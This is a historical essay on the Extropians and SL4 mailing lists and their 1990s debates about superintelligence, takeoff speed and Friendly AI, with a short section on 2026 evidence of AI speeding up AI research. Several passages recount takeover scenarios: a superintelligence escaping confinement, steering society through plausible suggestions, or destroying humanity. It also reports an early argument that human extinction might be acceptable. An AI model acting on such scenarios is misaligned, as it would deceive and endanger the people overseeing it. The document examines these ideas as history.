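# The Extropians and SL4 mailing lists and the origins of AI risk thinking

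## The two mailing lists: who ran them, who wrote there and how they worked

The Extropians list and SL4 were email discussion lists where people interested in far-future technology argued about superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task. The Extropy Institute, a small nonprofit in California, ran the Extropians list, which began in 1991. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence who posted there, opened SL4 in February 2000, when he was twenty. Universities and companies had not yet taken up the subject, and several people who later made careers of it first tried out their arguments on these lists.

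### Extropianism and its institute

Extropianism is the optimistic, largely libertarian form of transhumanism that the philosopher Max More set out from the late 1980s. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including death. More moved from Oxford to Los Angeles in 1987 for a doctorate, and the magazine *Extropy* began a year later. According to *The Subculture*, More and Tom Morrow (the pen name of Tom Bell) founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, with the futurist FM-2030 as third founding member, while the community was growing from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred. Extropians had their own handshake, and some took new names.

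"Extropy" is a made-up opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defined it as a measure of intelligence, information, vitality, opportunity and growth, among other things, and listed boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order as its five principles. Spontaneous order meant preferring markets and voluntary arrangements to central planning. More wrote that new technology "excites rather than frightens us", though the same passage favours careful and cautious development of powerful technologies. More also dismissed environmentalists' "doomsday predictions". A member who warned that a machine might end humanity would therefore be arguing against the group's general attitude, if not against any stated principle. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) gave a less friendly account of that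 attitude, describing a group that wanted to push every technology ahead as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way.

### What members had already read

Most later argument grew from an idea that I. J. Good, a British statistician, published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He made the argument in words, without a model of how large each gain would be. Decades later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky still complained that very little work had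 treated the thesis formally.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, named the idea and presented it as dangerous. In *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY*, a talk for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which forecasts based on the past would stop working. He described four ways this could happen: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

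Vinge was gloomy about safety. Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine and examine its results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner, with years of their own time to think, would surely find a way out. He also argued that built-in rules wouldn't help, because rules strict enough to work would make the machine plainly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Vinge named human extinction as one possible outcome and thought no government could stop the process, because every advance in automation brings too great an advantage to pass up.

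Members did not all use "Singularity" in Vinge's sense. For Vinge, the superhuman mind was its essential feature. More's *Principles* describe the Singularity as a time of change so fast and radical that nobody can foresee life beyond it, and add that only "some of us" expect it. A person could accept More's version without having any view about AI.

A third term, seed AI, came from Yudkowsky and means an AI that starts below human level and improves its own design, using each gain to make the next. When a newcomer asked in August 1999 what people meant by surviving the Singularity, another member spoke of crossing a sea of turmoil. Yudkowsky (1999) disagreed in *Re: Singularity?*. He wrote that, given a worldwide computer network, some seed AI code and a nanotechnology laboratory with poor internet security, it would all be over before anyone had time to panic.

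### The Extropians list

People joined an email list in those years by writing to a program. On lists that used majordomo, the free software the Extropians later adopted, they sent a message with the word "subscribe" in the body, as the SEUL Project, a Linux group, instructed its volunteers to do. They then received every message sent to the list's address. Owen (2000), in *Fwd: Re(2): Rules not to call me a dummy*, a message to an unrelated academic list, called this simplicity both the joy of the form and its weakness, because a joke, a political quarrel and a serious argument all arrive looking the same. To help readers tell messages apart, the Extropians asked for labels in the subject line, such as PHIL, SCI or CHAT. Their software also sent each reply to the whole list unless the writer changed the address by hand, which must have increased the volume of mail.

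The Extropians list was private for its first years. Burch (1998), writing as a director of the institute in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*, recalled that only institute members and other paying subscribers could take part then, and that most of the talk was among people who already knew each other. May (1996), in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, told the Cypherpunks, a list of cryptography activists, that the Extropians had exchanged more mail each day than they had for most of 1993. After complaints about noise, the managers tried ratings for posters and their posts, and even attempted quotas. May thought these measures did more harm than the noise had, and left by early 1994. An official count that Wilson (1994) forwarded to the Cypherpunks in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* recorded only 24 messages from 21 people between 23 May and 3 June. By January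 1996 May was hearing secondhand that the list carried less than one message a day.

The list revived as a public forum. On 25 July 1996, More announced that it had moved to a new server under a new administrator, David McFadzean, and that posts were now appearing in a web archive. Burch dated the change to free subscription about a year earlier, to mid-1995. There may have been two steps, or Burch may have misremembered the year, but May reported near-silence on the list, so the revival itself probably came in 1996.

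Members could discuss almost anything, according to the welcome file that McFadzean (1996) posted that October in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*. It listed life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of revival), AI, nanotechnology, ethics, economics, art and space. But the fourth rule prohibited "debating the basics", such as arguing for socialized medicine or for dying a natural death at sixty. Members would refute such arguments and eventually ignore them. McFadzean added an essay by Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, who told newcomers to read some of the recommended books before asking questions. Finney thought that people who found the principles immoral, rather than impractical, would gain little from the list, and that arguing that governments are good for us wasted everyone's time.

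Such a rule let members discuss uploaded minds or self-improving machines without defending the premise each time. It also kept away the people most likely to doubt that technical progress was good for humanity, or to suggest that a government should intervene. Members welcomed practical objections but were less receptive to moral ones.

Enforcement was light and sometimes odd. In 1996 the list had a "private legal code", with the administrator as judge and an adjudicator for appeals. Burch's 1998 rules replaced this with a complaints procedure. Complainants had to name the offending message and certify that they had tried in good faith to settle the matter privately. An expelled member could appeal to a panel of institute members, if the institute could assemble one. In June 1999 a subscriber proposed, in *Re: Improving the Extropians list*, a limit of three posts a day and five kilobytes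 a message. A similar quota had failed in 1993, and the institute stayed with persuasion. In *List Rules Part 1*, Russell (2001), writing as the institute's operations officer, told a member who said that enforcement hardly existed that "a spontaneous order of sorts" had always sorted things out. Russell gave one exception, a 1999 moratorium on arguments about guns.

### From the Singularitarian list to SL4

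Yudkowsky wanted a narrower list, and got it at the second attempt. In April 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky 1999) announced a restricted list for people who were working to bring the Singularity about, not just expecting it. The charter gives the launch date as Sunday 11 March, evidently a slip for 11 April, which was a Sunday and is the date in the covering message. Yudkowsky wrote warmly of the Extropians at their best, but reported three standing complaints: too little talk about what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. The new list would therefore admit people for their time, brains, influence or money. Because money was scarcer than brains, millionaires with even a slight interest could join on easier terms. Posts were semi-confidential by default, and most were to be announcements.

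On SL4, Yudkowsky barred discussion of whether a future is desirable in principle, along with nearly all philosophy, ethics and morality, and referred anyone who wanted these back to the Extropians list. The members' shared aim was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. Under the charter, they could object on ethical grounds to a particular proposal for immediate action, but could not start a discussion about whether superintelligence would be good for people at all.

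SL4's name refers to the fourth and highest of Yudkowsky's "shock levels", a scale of how radical a future a person can discuss calmly. Level 4 includes the Singularity and minds far beyond the human. *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, suggested that readers had found their own level if the lower ones bored them and the higher ones looked flaky. Yudkowsky (2000) observed in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that almost everyone was applying the scale to what fascinated them, when it was supposed to measure what no longer shocked them. The original meaning explains the list better, because SL4 was for people who were no longer shocked by Level 4 ideas.

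The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates SL4's first message to 6 February 2000. In its early months SL4 used Onelist, the free commercial host that the Singularitarian list also used. In April 2000, Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article*, replied to a subscriber who had circulated a newspaper report of the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning that new technologies might bring about something like human extinction. Onelist had added a credit card advertisement below the subscriber's message.

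In November 2000, a quarrel about astrology and mysticism on the Extropians list showed how the two lists differed. More (2000), in *What is appropriate to the Extropians email list*, agreed with Yudkowsky that plain pseudoscience did not belong, but called Yudkowsky's view of what was appropriate "overly narrow" and defended some discussion of subjects such as meditation. On SL4, by contrast, Yudkowsky had the final say. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with moderation and a preference for advanced topics over "rehashing the basics". New members posted an introduction describing their fields and reading, so that others could look up the background a writer was assuming.

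Both lists discouraged argument about their basic premises. Members of the Extropians list were not supposed to reopen the case for liberty and long life, and SL4 members were expected to accept that superintelligence was possible and worth preparing for. This rule on SL4 favoured long technical arguments between people who knew each other's positions, and left little room for beginners or for sceptics who doubted that such a machine could exist. SL4's web page recommended the chat room as "sometimes newbie-friendly", in contrast to the list. The rule did not fully work, and one later reader's main complaints about SL4 were repetition and a lack of moderation.

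The two groups never fully separated. The Extropy Institute lent its chat server for SL4's first online meeting in 2002. By 2004 the two organisations' chat services ran on the same machine and had many of the same visitors, though SL4 disclaimed any affiliation.

### Decline, and the move to blogs

Former members disagree about when SL4 faded. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* puts the decline a couple of years after the list opened, when regulars drifted to the chat room. Others remember good discussion until Overcoming Bias appeared. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started that blog in November 2006, and its early contributors included Yudkowsky, Finney and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In February 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, a community blog that began with posts from Overcoming Bias. People could read a blog without subscribing, which mattered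 a lot, and at least one SL4 member took an idea to Overcoming Bias for that reason. When a reader proposed in March 2011 that somebody formally close SL4, the list was long defunct, and LessWrong was about a thousand times as active. The proposal got a muted response, and most later messages were spam.

The Extropians list continued after the institute, which closed in 2006 and declared its mission "essentially completed". By then the list had restarted on a new platform as extropy-chat, following technical trouble, with many of the same people.

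### Who actually wrote there

Popular accounts name famous people as members of the Extropians list. *a double feature on the extropians* names Marvin Minsky, a founder of academic AI, alongside Drexler, Hanson and Bostrom. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* copies an encyclopaedia's list of members, which adds the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange of WikiLeaks. Neither points to messages by Minsky, Kurzweil or Assange, and being named as a member may mean only that someone subscribed. Personal recollections are no more reliable. *My Recollection* lists Drexler, Hanson and Goertzel among the big names of the time but expresses uncertainty about who was on the list.

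There is better evidence that others wrote to the lists. Yudkowsky's messages appear throughout both archives, and everyone who joined the Extropians in 1996 received Finney's essay. Hanson and Bostrom argued about superintelligence on the Extropians list in the late 1990s. Wei Dai, a cryptographic engineer, wrote to both lists and in January 1998 founded another, the "everything" list, to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who developed the idea of contracts enforced by software, joined Drexler and five other Extropians in publishing forecasts in 1995. The forecasts clearly place Szabo in the group, but they don't show that he wrote to either list.

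### The archives

Anyone who wrote only in the early years has left no public trace. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that the old list was private and that forwarding a post required its writer's permission. A public archive would mean asking "a ton of people" for permission, he wrote, and anything of value there was "essentially lost". The private period ended in July 1996, when More announced a publicly accessible archive. McFadzean's welcome file of that year warned subscribers that their posts would appear in it, so the surviving messages of 1996 and 1997 come from people who had notice. Some later accounts treat everything before 1998 as private, which looks like a mistake.

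Those messages were public for years but hard to find until Dai put up a copy, because the site that held them blocked search engines. The searchable version of 2026 began with about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 people over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day. Its maker then added extropy-chat, which brought the total to 256,000 over twenty years. There is a gap of about a year and a half between the old archive and the new one, in the early 2000s, when SL4 was already running and Yudkowsky's views on AI were changing.

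## What the Extropians list argued about superintelligence, 1996 to 2000

Within six weeks after the public archive opened, members of the Extropians list were arguing about whether a superintelligence could kill everyone and whether anyone could stop it.

### The thread of August and September 1996

The argument began when More remarked that superintelligent machines would probably arrive before good robots. The machines would live in the computer networks people depend on. They would need humans for physical work but could extort a great deal from them, so More wanted researchers to pay attention to the values they built into the machines. Hanson (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, replied that More gave too much weight to values and too little to social institutions. The United States is not usually at war with Mexico, and Hanson thought this had little to do with how much individual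 Americans value Mexican lives. He pointed instead to armies that deter other nations, laws that deter criminals, and people's need for each other. He saw little to fear from free AIs that owned property and had allies, except that they might take people's jobs.

The next day Hanson added that legal and military deterrence works on agents with many different values. If so, nobody would have to give a machine good values before switching it on. That would help, because Anders Sandberg (1996), a Swedish transhumanist, had just warned in the same thread that values might be hard to code.

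On 30 August, Bostrom (1996), then at the London School of Economics, asked whether Hanson meant that a somewhat malicious AI would leave people alone because harming them was illegal and the police would come and get it. Hanson accepted this reading, writing that "in the worst case, we would hunt it down and kill it". If that was not enough deterrence, he wrote, people might kill all its kin too.

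A threat like this works only on an AI that expects to lose the fight, and Bostrom questioned that assumption in his answer of 3 September. He thought people could switch off a misbehaving AI that was only somewhat cleverer than a brilliant human, but list members were talking about a machine a million times faster than a brain. Such a machine might seem decent while steering a whole society through suggestions that each sounded reasonable. Bostrom admitted that this depended on how much sociology and psychology remained to be discovered, and on how close to disaster the world already was. He still thought that a malicious superintelligence, if it were the only one in the world, could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

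Hanson agreed the same day that with one mean super-AI and everyone else far behind, "we would be at its mercy". But he doubted this would happen, because he expected AIs to stay close enough in ability to police each other. The two men were still arguing years later about whether one AI could get that far ahead, with other people taking sides.

Dan Clemmensen, another regular, thought Bostrom was too cautious. He argued that an AI could add computing capacity, use the extra intelligence to find further improvements, and so destroy humanity in weeks if that were its goal. Clemmensen (1996) added that even without malice, the AI would probably destroy humanity as a side effect unless it had the active preservation of humanity as a goal. This claim is much more worrying than Bostrom's, because it means that an AI merely indifferent to people would be dangerous. But Clemmensen gave no argument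 for "probably" in that message. He needed to show that the AI's projects would use up things people need to live, and that people would be worth less to it than those things.

Eric Watt Forste disputed the second of these points. A superintelligence that wanted to act in the world would need senses and limbs, and Forste (1996) noted that five billion humans already had them. Humans also held vast amounts of local knowledge about resources. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that no central planner can collect such knowledge, and that markets use it through prices. Forste concluded that a superintelligence would do better to trade with people than to work everything out for itself. In a later message that evening, he argued that even an AI that valued destroying civilisation would have other projects that benefited from human cooperation. These would damp its destructive wish, much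 as desire for money or sex usually damps bloodlust in people. Forste asked for solid counterarguments.

The next day, Clemmensen described what he would do as part of the first superintelligence. He would make himself smarter, gain control of a lot of money and solve the remaining engineering problems of nanotechnology. Then he would order machine tools, hire people to make the first assemblers (machines that build things atom by atom) and let the assemblers copy themselves. Within weeks, the superintelligence would have more senses and limbs than all of humanity.

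The timetable is hard to believe, since "the remaining engineering problems" included most of the work of developing the technology. But Clemmensen's reply would hold even if the timetable were fifty years rather than weeks, because Forste's argument protects people only while hiring them costs less than replacing them. Clemmensen himself found this uncomfortable. He could not justify preserving humanity on utilitarian grounds and hoped a superintelligence would discover a compelling reason to be nice. He also wrongly expected a superintelligence within a decade.

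On 4 September Bostrom returned to Hanson's idea that AIs would police each other. He argued that an AI that made a breakthrough, perhaps by being first to use nanotechnology, could win before anyone else knew there was a contest. Even if progress was slow and there were many AIs, the later ones might descend from the first and inherit its values. Bostrom listed three ways the first AI could go bad: a programming accident, builders with bad aims, or a discovery by sufficiently intelligent beings that annihilating humans is for the best, in which case he wondered if perhaps we should let it happen. Policing would fail in the last two cases, because bad builders would be powerful enough to put their values into later machines too, and a shared moral discovery would affect every machine.

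Hanson's proposal works best against accidents, because separate teams need not make the same mistake. One weakness, which Bostrom did not mention, is that AIs that police each other have reasons to enforce rules that protect AIs. Hanson relied on mutual need between people and AIs to extend that protection to humans, but Clemmensen had just argued that this need would be brief.

Later that month, in *Darwinian Extropy*, Hanson (1996) asked why a superintelligence should understand itself any better than people understand themselves, or gain much from doing so. Clemmensen answered that nobody knows the basics of human cognition, whereas people understand computers because they designed them. That is true of the hardware, but it does not follow that anyone, human or machine, would understand what made a particular program intelligent.

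### Vinge's Singularity, September 1998

Two years later Hanson tried to make the argument more orderly. He wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea, and 13 did. Good, Minsky, Drexler and Szabo were among those who did not. Vinge responded to the comments, and the Extropians list held an open debate from 6 to 20 September 1998.

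Max More was sure that human-level AI would come, but in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) he doubted that drastic superintelligence would quickly follow. He argued that fast minds would still have to wait for experiments and for slower colleagues. He also pointed out that human cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not made anyone much smarter.

Bostrom's comment shows a change in his view since 1996. He now called it a mistake to think that any sufficiently intelligent being would revolt and pursue some worthy goal. He wrote that a superintelligence might make it its sole purpose to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, although he could not imagine why anyone would choose to build such a superintelligence. He thought a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake.

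The main dispute was between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky defended a hard takeoff, a sudden and local rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, as opposed to a soft takeoff, in which the rise is gradual and spread across the economy. His argument began with a seed AI with fixed computing power, which could gain intelligence only by optimising its own code. "Transcend Point" was his name for the stage at which each gain in intelligence produces another at least as large.

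Suppose each unit of added intelligence lets the AI find improvements worth *k* further units. If *k* is one half, an initial gain of one unit levels off at two units in total. If *k* is one or more, the AI's intelligence keeps growing until some other resource runs out. This is why Yudkowsky expected "sharp snaps and bottlenecks" and thought a smooth climb unlikely.

Hanson (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, asked where such estimates came from if not from other cases of growing intelligence. He drew three lessons from the hundred thousand years that humans have been improving themselves. People try the easy, valuable improvements first, so later ones are harder to find even for someone smarter. Growth is social, because the whole world economy improves together. Big, easy wins are very rare, so most growth comes from many small improvements. He therefore questioned why an isolated seed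 AI should find a long run of big wins. In the illustration's terms, he expected *k* to fall as the AI used up the easy improvements.

Yudkowsky (1998), in the same exchange, replied that nothing in nature enhances itself. He described evolution improving human brains as A optimising B, and a seed AI as C optimising C. He also disputed the history, arguing that over long periods evolution seemed to stand still and then leap, as with the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. AI research looked to him like "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures".

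Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, pointed out that Yudkowsky was now using analogies too. He argued that human cultures choose what to teach their young, so they fully qualify as self-enhancing. He also argued that the leaps in human history were leaps in the rate of growth, and that the number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. He allowed that past jumps might lead one to expect faster growth in future, but thought they gave little support to "AI gods in a few weeks".

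One of Yudkowsky's examples of a big win was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It searched for useful rules of thumb and could revise the rules that guided its search, which made it about the closest anyone had come to building a seed AI. Yudkowsky thought the key to going further was adding new domains, above all the design of the AI's own architecture. Hanson objected that Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson, that researchers had already found most of the big wins and progress now depended on collecting a great many small pieces of knowledge. Lenat went on to do this in CYC, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer. Hanson also suggested a test. If AI rested on half a dozen insights, someone could write them on one page, and whoever understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone.

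Hanson had the better of this exchange. Lenat's opinion does not prove that his next project was the right one, but EURISKO improved itself for a while and did not take off. Yudkowsky could call that a bottleneck, but "breakthroughs and bottlenecks" fits a program that stalls as well as one that takes off, so EURISKO could hardly count for or against him. Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the dispute on Overcoming Bias in 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published that exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which includes a post by Hanson titled "I Heart Cyc" and a live debate from 2011.

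Hanson tried to keep everyone on Vinge's version of the Singularity, but failed. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) records that on 16 September Vinge sent a list of scenarios in order of likelihood. The most likely was a very hard takeoff spread over many small connected processors. The second was no Singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle". As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhumans, and would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast.

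### The doubling calculation

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, quoted what he thought was the nearest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth. It came from "Staring into the Singularity", an essay in which Yudkowsky also urged people to hasten the event. Yudkowsky argued that computer speeds double about every two years because researchers make them faster. If the researchers are themselves computers, they spend two years on the first doubling and then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4. Yudkowsky had already posted to the list in November 1996 that computer power would therefore go to infinity four years after the computers doing the research reach human equivalence. Hanson (1996), in *extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied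 that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had yet to show why power should double every two *subjective* years.

The second objection matters more. Yudkowsky's sum works only if every doubling takes the same amount of work. A variation that neither man posted shows how much depends on this. Let each doubling need *r* times the work of the last, done by researchers who now think twice as fast. Each doubling then takes *r*/2 times as long as the one before. As long as *r* is below 2, the total is

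2 + 2(*r*/2) + 2(*r*/2)² + … = 2/(1 − *r*/2) years.

| *r* | First three doublings (years) | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.125 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.805 | 16 | 40 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 20 | never |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.125 | 67 | never |

At *r* = 2 the extra speed exactly cancels the extra difficulty, so growth is exponential. Above 2, progress slows down. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the thousandfold column is more useful.

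Hanson had made the same point in words in his comment. Some people, he wrote, assume that an engineer working to become 1% smarter will find the task equally hard after each improvement. That assumption is *r* = 1, and it does give infinity in a finite time. But schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. For decades, computers had made chip designers more capable without speeding up Moore's law, the steady doubling in the power of chips. The chip example seems to fit a value of *r* near 2, but it is weak evidence because human brains, which were not speeding up, still did much of the design work.

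The table also shows that growth can explode even when each improvement is harder than the last. This happens at *r* = 1.5, where each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. Hanson's objection needed difficulty to grow at least as fast as ability, which his examples made plausible but did not establish.

In the 1998 debate he added that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast computers doubled in power, and that doubling the number of computer researchers next year would surely not halve the doubling time either. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a plausible scenario. It left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence beyond speed. He made a bolder forecast himself: given computing power equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help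 him, he thought he could produce an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Nobody on the list could check this forecast, which expressed his confidence in his own design.

Damien Sullivan (1998), another commenter, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. This loop had produced exponential growth, but Sullivan saw no reason why the next step should be explosive.

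### Finney's doubts, and Szabo's

Finney (1996), in *Extropian Form Letter*, thought Yudkowsky's big picture plausible but his dates very uncertain, since AI had made almost no progress despite predictions going back to the 1950s. In 1998 he was more open to rapid change. He suggested that once computers had problem-solving methods as good as people's and far more total power than all human brains, problem-solving ability might grow in proportion to that power. Hanson replied that even then, ability would double only every two years or so, which was perhaps too slow for Vinge's scenario. Finney also questioned the claim that humans could understand nothing about superhuman minds, arguing that a butterfly understands nothing of human life but successfully predicts that a large animal may be a threat.

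Finney made his fullest statement in October 2000, replying to a member called Eugene who was contemplating "final actions" to stop anyone evolving a self-improving AI. Finney (2000), *Eugene's nuclear threat*, listed what one had to assume to get from such a project to the end of humanity: that the method works at all, that the AI meets no bottleneck, that it wants to wipe people out, that it succeeds, and that this would be bad. He suspected that a mind's complexity might grow faster than its intelligence, making each improvement harder than the last, which corresponds to *r* greater than 2 in the table above. J. R. Molloy (2000) replied that a smarter brain is better at seeing how to improve itself. That is true, but it leaves open whether this ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

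Finney's last assumption divided people most. He wrote that replacing humanity with something "more aware, more perceptive, more intelligent and more conscious" might not be entirely evil, although he did not say it should happen. A member named Samantha asked what framework could let anyone step outside humanity and judge that. Hanson (2000) thought Finney had described such a framework well enough, and that any framework valuing more than human DNA left the possibility open. Finney's main advice to Eugene, which does not depend on this assumption, was that with so many uncertain steps, nobody should be sure enough to act drastically.

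Szabo set out his objections much later, in a January 2011 blog post. He accepted that computers help to improve computers, and dated this back to the first compiler. But he argued that physical limits would eventually flatten every growth curve, and he doubted that "general intelligence" existed. Because an economy runs on specialisation, he expected specialised machines to beat a general one in the marketplace. The point about limits is correct but proves little, because the limits may lie many doublings away. In *Beware Pascal's Scams*, Szabo also warned against movements that ask people to worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. He thought people were too uncertain about such odds to trust calculations based on them, such as one that justifies spending nearly a million dollars on a one in a thousand chance of a billion. This warning applies to AI risk only if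 the probability is tiny, and the list had been arguing about whether it was.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI now speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the developer Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI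 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. These findings support Yudkowsky's argument about feedback, and the success of general-purpose models counts against Szabo's bet on specialised ones. But the improvement comes from a company's staff, computers and models working together, which is much closer to Hanson's social growth than to a lone seed AI rewriting itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half after counting the extra computing power that Anthropic would have bought for experiments. Because the inputs were growing too, the figures are not enough to calculate *r*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence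 within a year. Hanson and Yudkowsky were disputing in 1998 whether it would compound, and one year of faster progress is too little to tell.

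## How Yudkowsky moved from hastening the Singularity to Friendly AI

In these debates Yudkowsky argued that a takeoff would be fast, and he wanted it to start as soon as possible. By 1998 he accepted that it might kill everyone. He later said that he did not treat this risk as a reason to stop until late 2002.

### The moral argument for speed

On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky, then seventeen, told the Extropians that he had put "Staring into the Singularity" on the web. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) described the essay as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible smarter-than-human minds would be. The essay included the doubling calculation and what he called the "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

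Hastening the Singularity was an "interim" purpose because it would serve only until a greater mind found the real one. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructed the reasoning, which he dated to 1997. People do not know whether life has a meaning, he argued. If it has none, all outcomes are worth zero, so that possibility gives no reason to prefer one choice over another. If it has one, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so people need a superintelligence to find it. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do if anything is.

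In symbols, let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, and *V* the value of some action if it does. The action's expected value is

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pV*.

Since *p* multiplies the value of every action, the best action is the same whether *p* is 90% or 1%. Yudkowsky (1998) used this step in *Singularity Analysis*, where he gave a moderate probability to life being meaningless and wrote that the possibility "cancels out". The argument also gave him an answer to anyone who said that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, which was that either doing so was right, or nothing was right and so building the machine was not wrong.

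The arithmetic is correct, but the argument leaves out a case. Yudkowsky later saw that he had assumed any sufficiently intelligent mind would feel compelled to do what is right. But survival might matter to people even if no argument could make it matter to every possible mind. In that case, outcomes differ in value and nothing cancels out. A machine that killed everyone would be a disaster by human standards, which his calculation left out.

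### Accepting the danger in 1998

On 7 September 1998, the second day of the list's debate about Vinge, Yudkowsky posted that he had changed his mind about what superintelligences, which he called "Powers", would do to people. He had once been sure that the Powers would be ethical, and had taken this to mean that he would survive and become one. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) still expected them to be ethical, but no longer thought this would stop them from taking people apart "for spare atoms". Efficiency might require it even if people posed no threat. Clemmensen had given the list a similar warning two years earlier.

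His view of what people should do stayed the same. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" by the probabilities of such dark possibilities varying between 0% and 90%. He argued that humanity would certainly die out within a billion years, and that some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction. He saw no reason to put that choice off, even if people could.

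One answer is that a later generation might know more about what it was building. Even though humanity will end one day, losing the time before then could still matter. Yudkowsky was treating human deaths as a sacrifice that might be worth making for "something greater", so the size of the risk hardly mattered to him.

Bostrom made the case for caution to Yudkowsky that December. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that a superintelligence that recognised good and bad might still not be motivated to do good. He wanted its makers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival, and to take as many precautions as they had time for.

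Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the programmers chose the wrong values, or if two values conflicted. He also asked Bostrom to define "human", because an AI that valued human survival but had too rigid a definition might keep people alive for ever while forbidding them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom. He thought errors in the original goals would either cancel out or build up as the AI developed. If an AI would otherwise exterminate humanity, he thought built-in constraints had about a 1% chance of producing "paradise" instead. He wanted programmers to make the AI look for correct answers rather than give it a particular set of answers.

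These are good reasons to think that writing goals for a powerful machine is hard. Yudkowsky used them only against Bostrom's proposal, but they also apply to his own. Programmers would still have to tell a machine what counts as a correct moral answer, and a mistake there could build up in the same way. He admitted that there would be a "REAL problem" if superintelligences were not bound by morality, but saw no way to find out "short of trying it". He refused to compromise on timing, writing that a delay would always do harm, though circumstances might affect how much.

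### The Plan to Singularity

Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first full version of Yudkowsky's strategy to 1 January 2000, when he posted it to the Extropians and two other lists. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and AI as the best way to reach the Singularity. He therefore thought a seed AI had to arrive before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. His target was 2010, or preferably 2005. These dates were deadlines for winning the race, and he did not claim they were the most likely ones.

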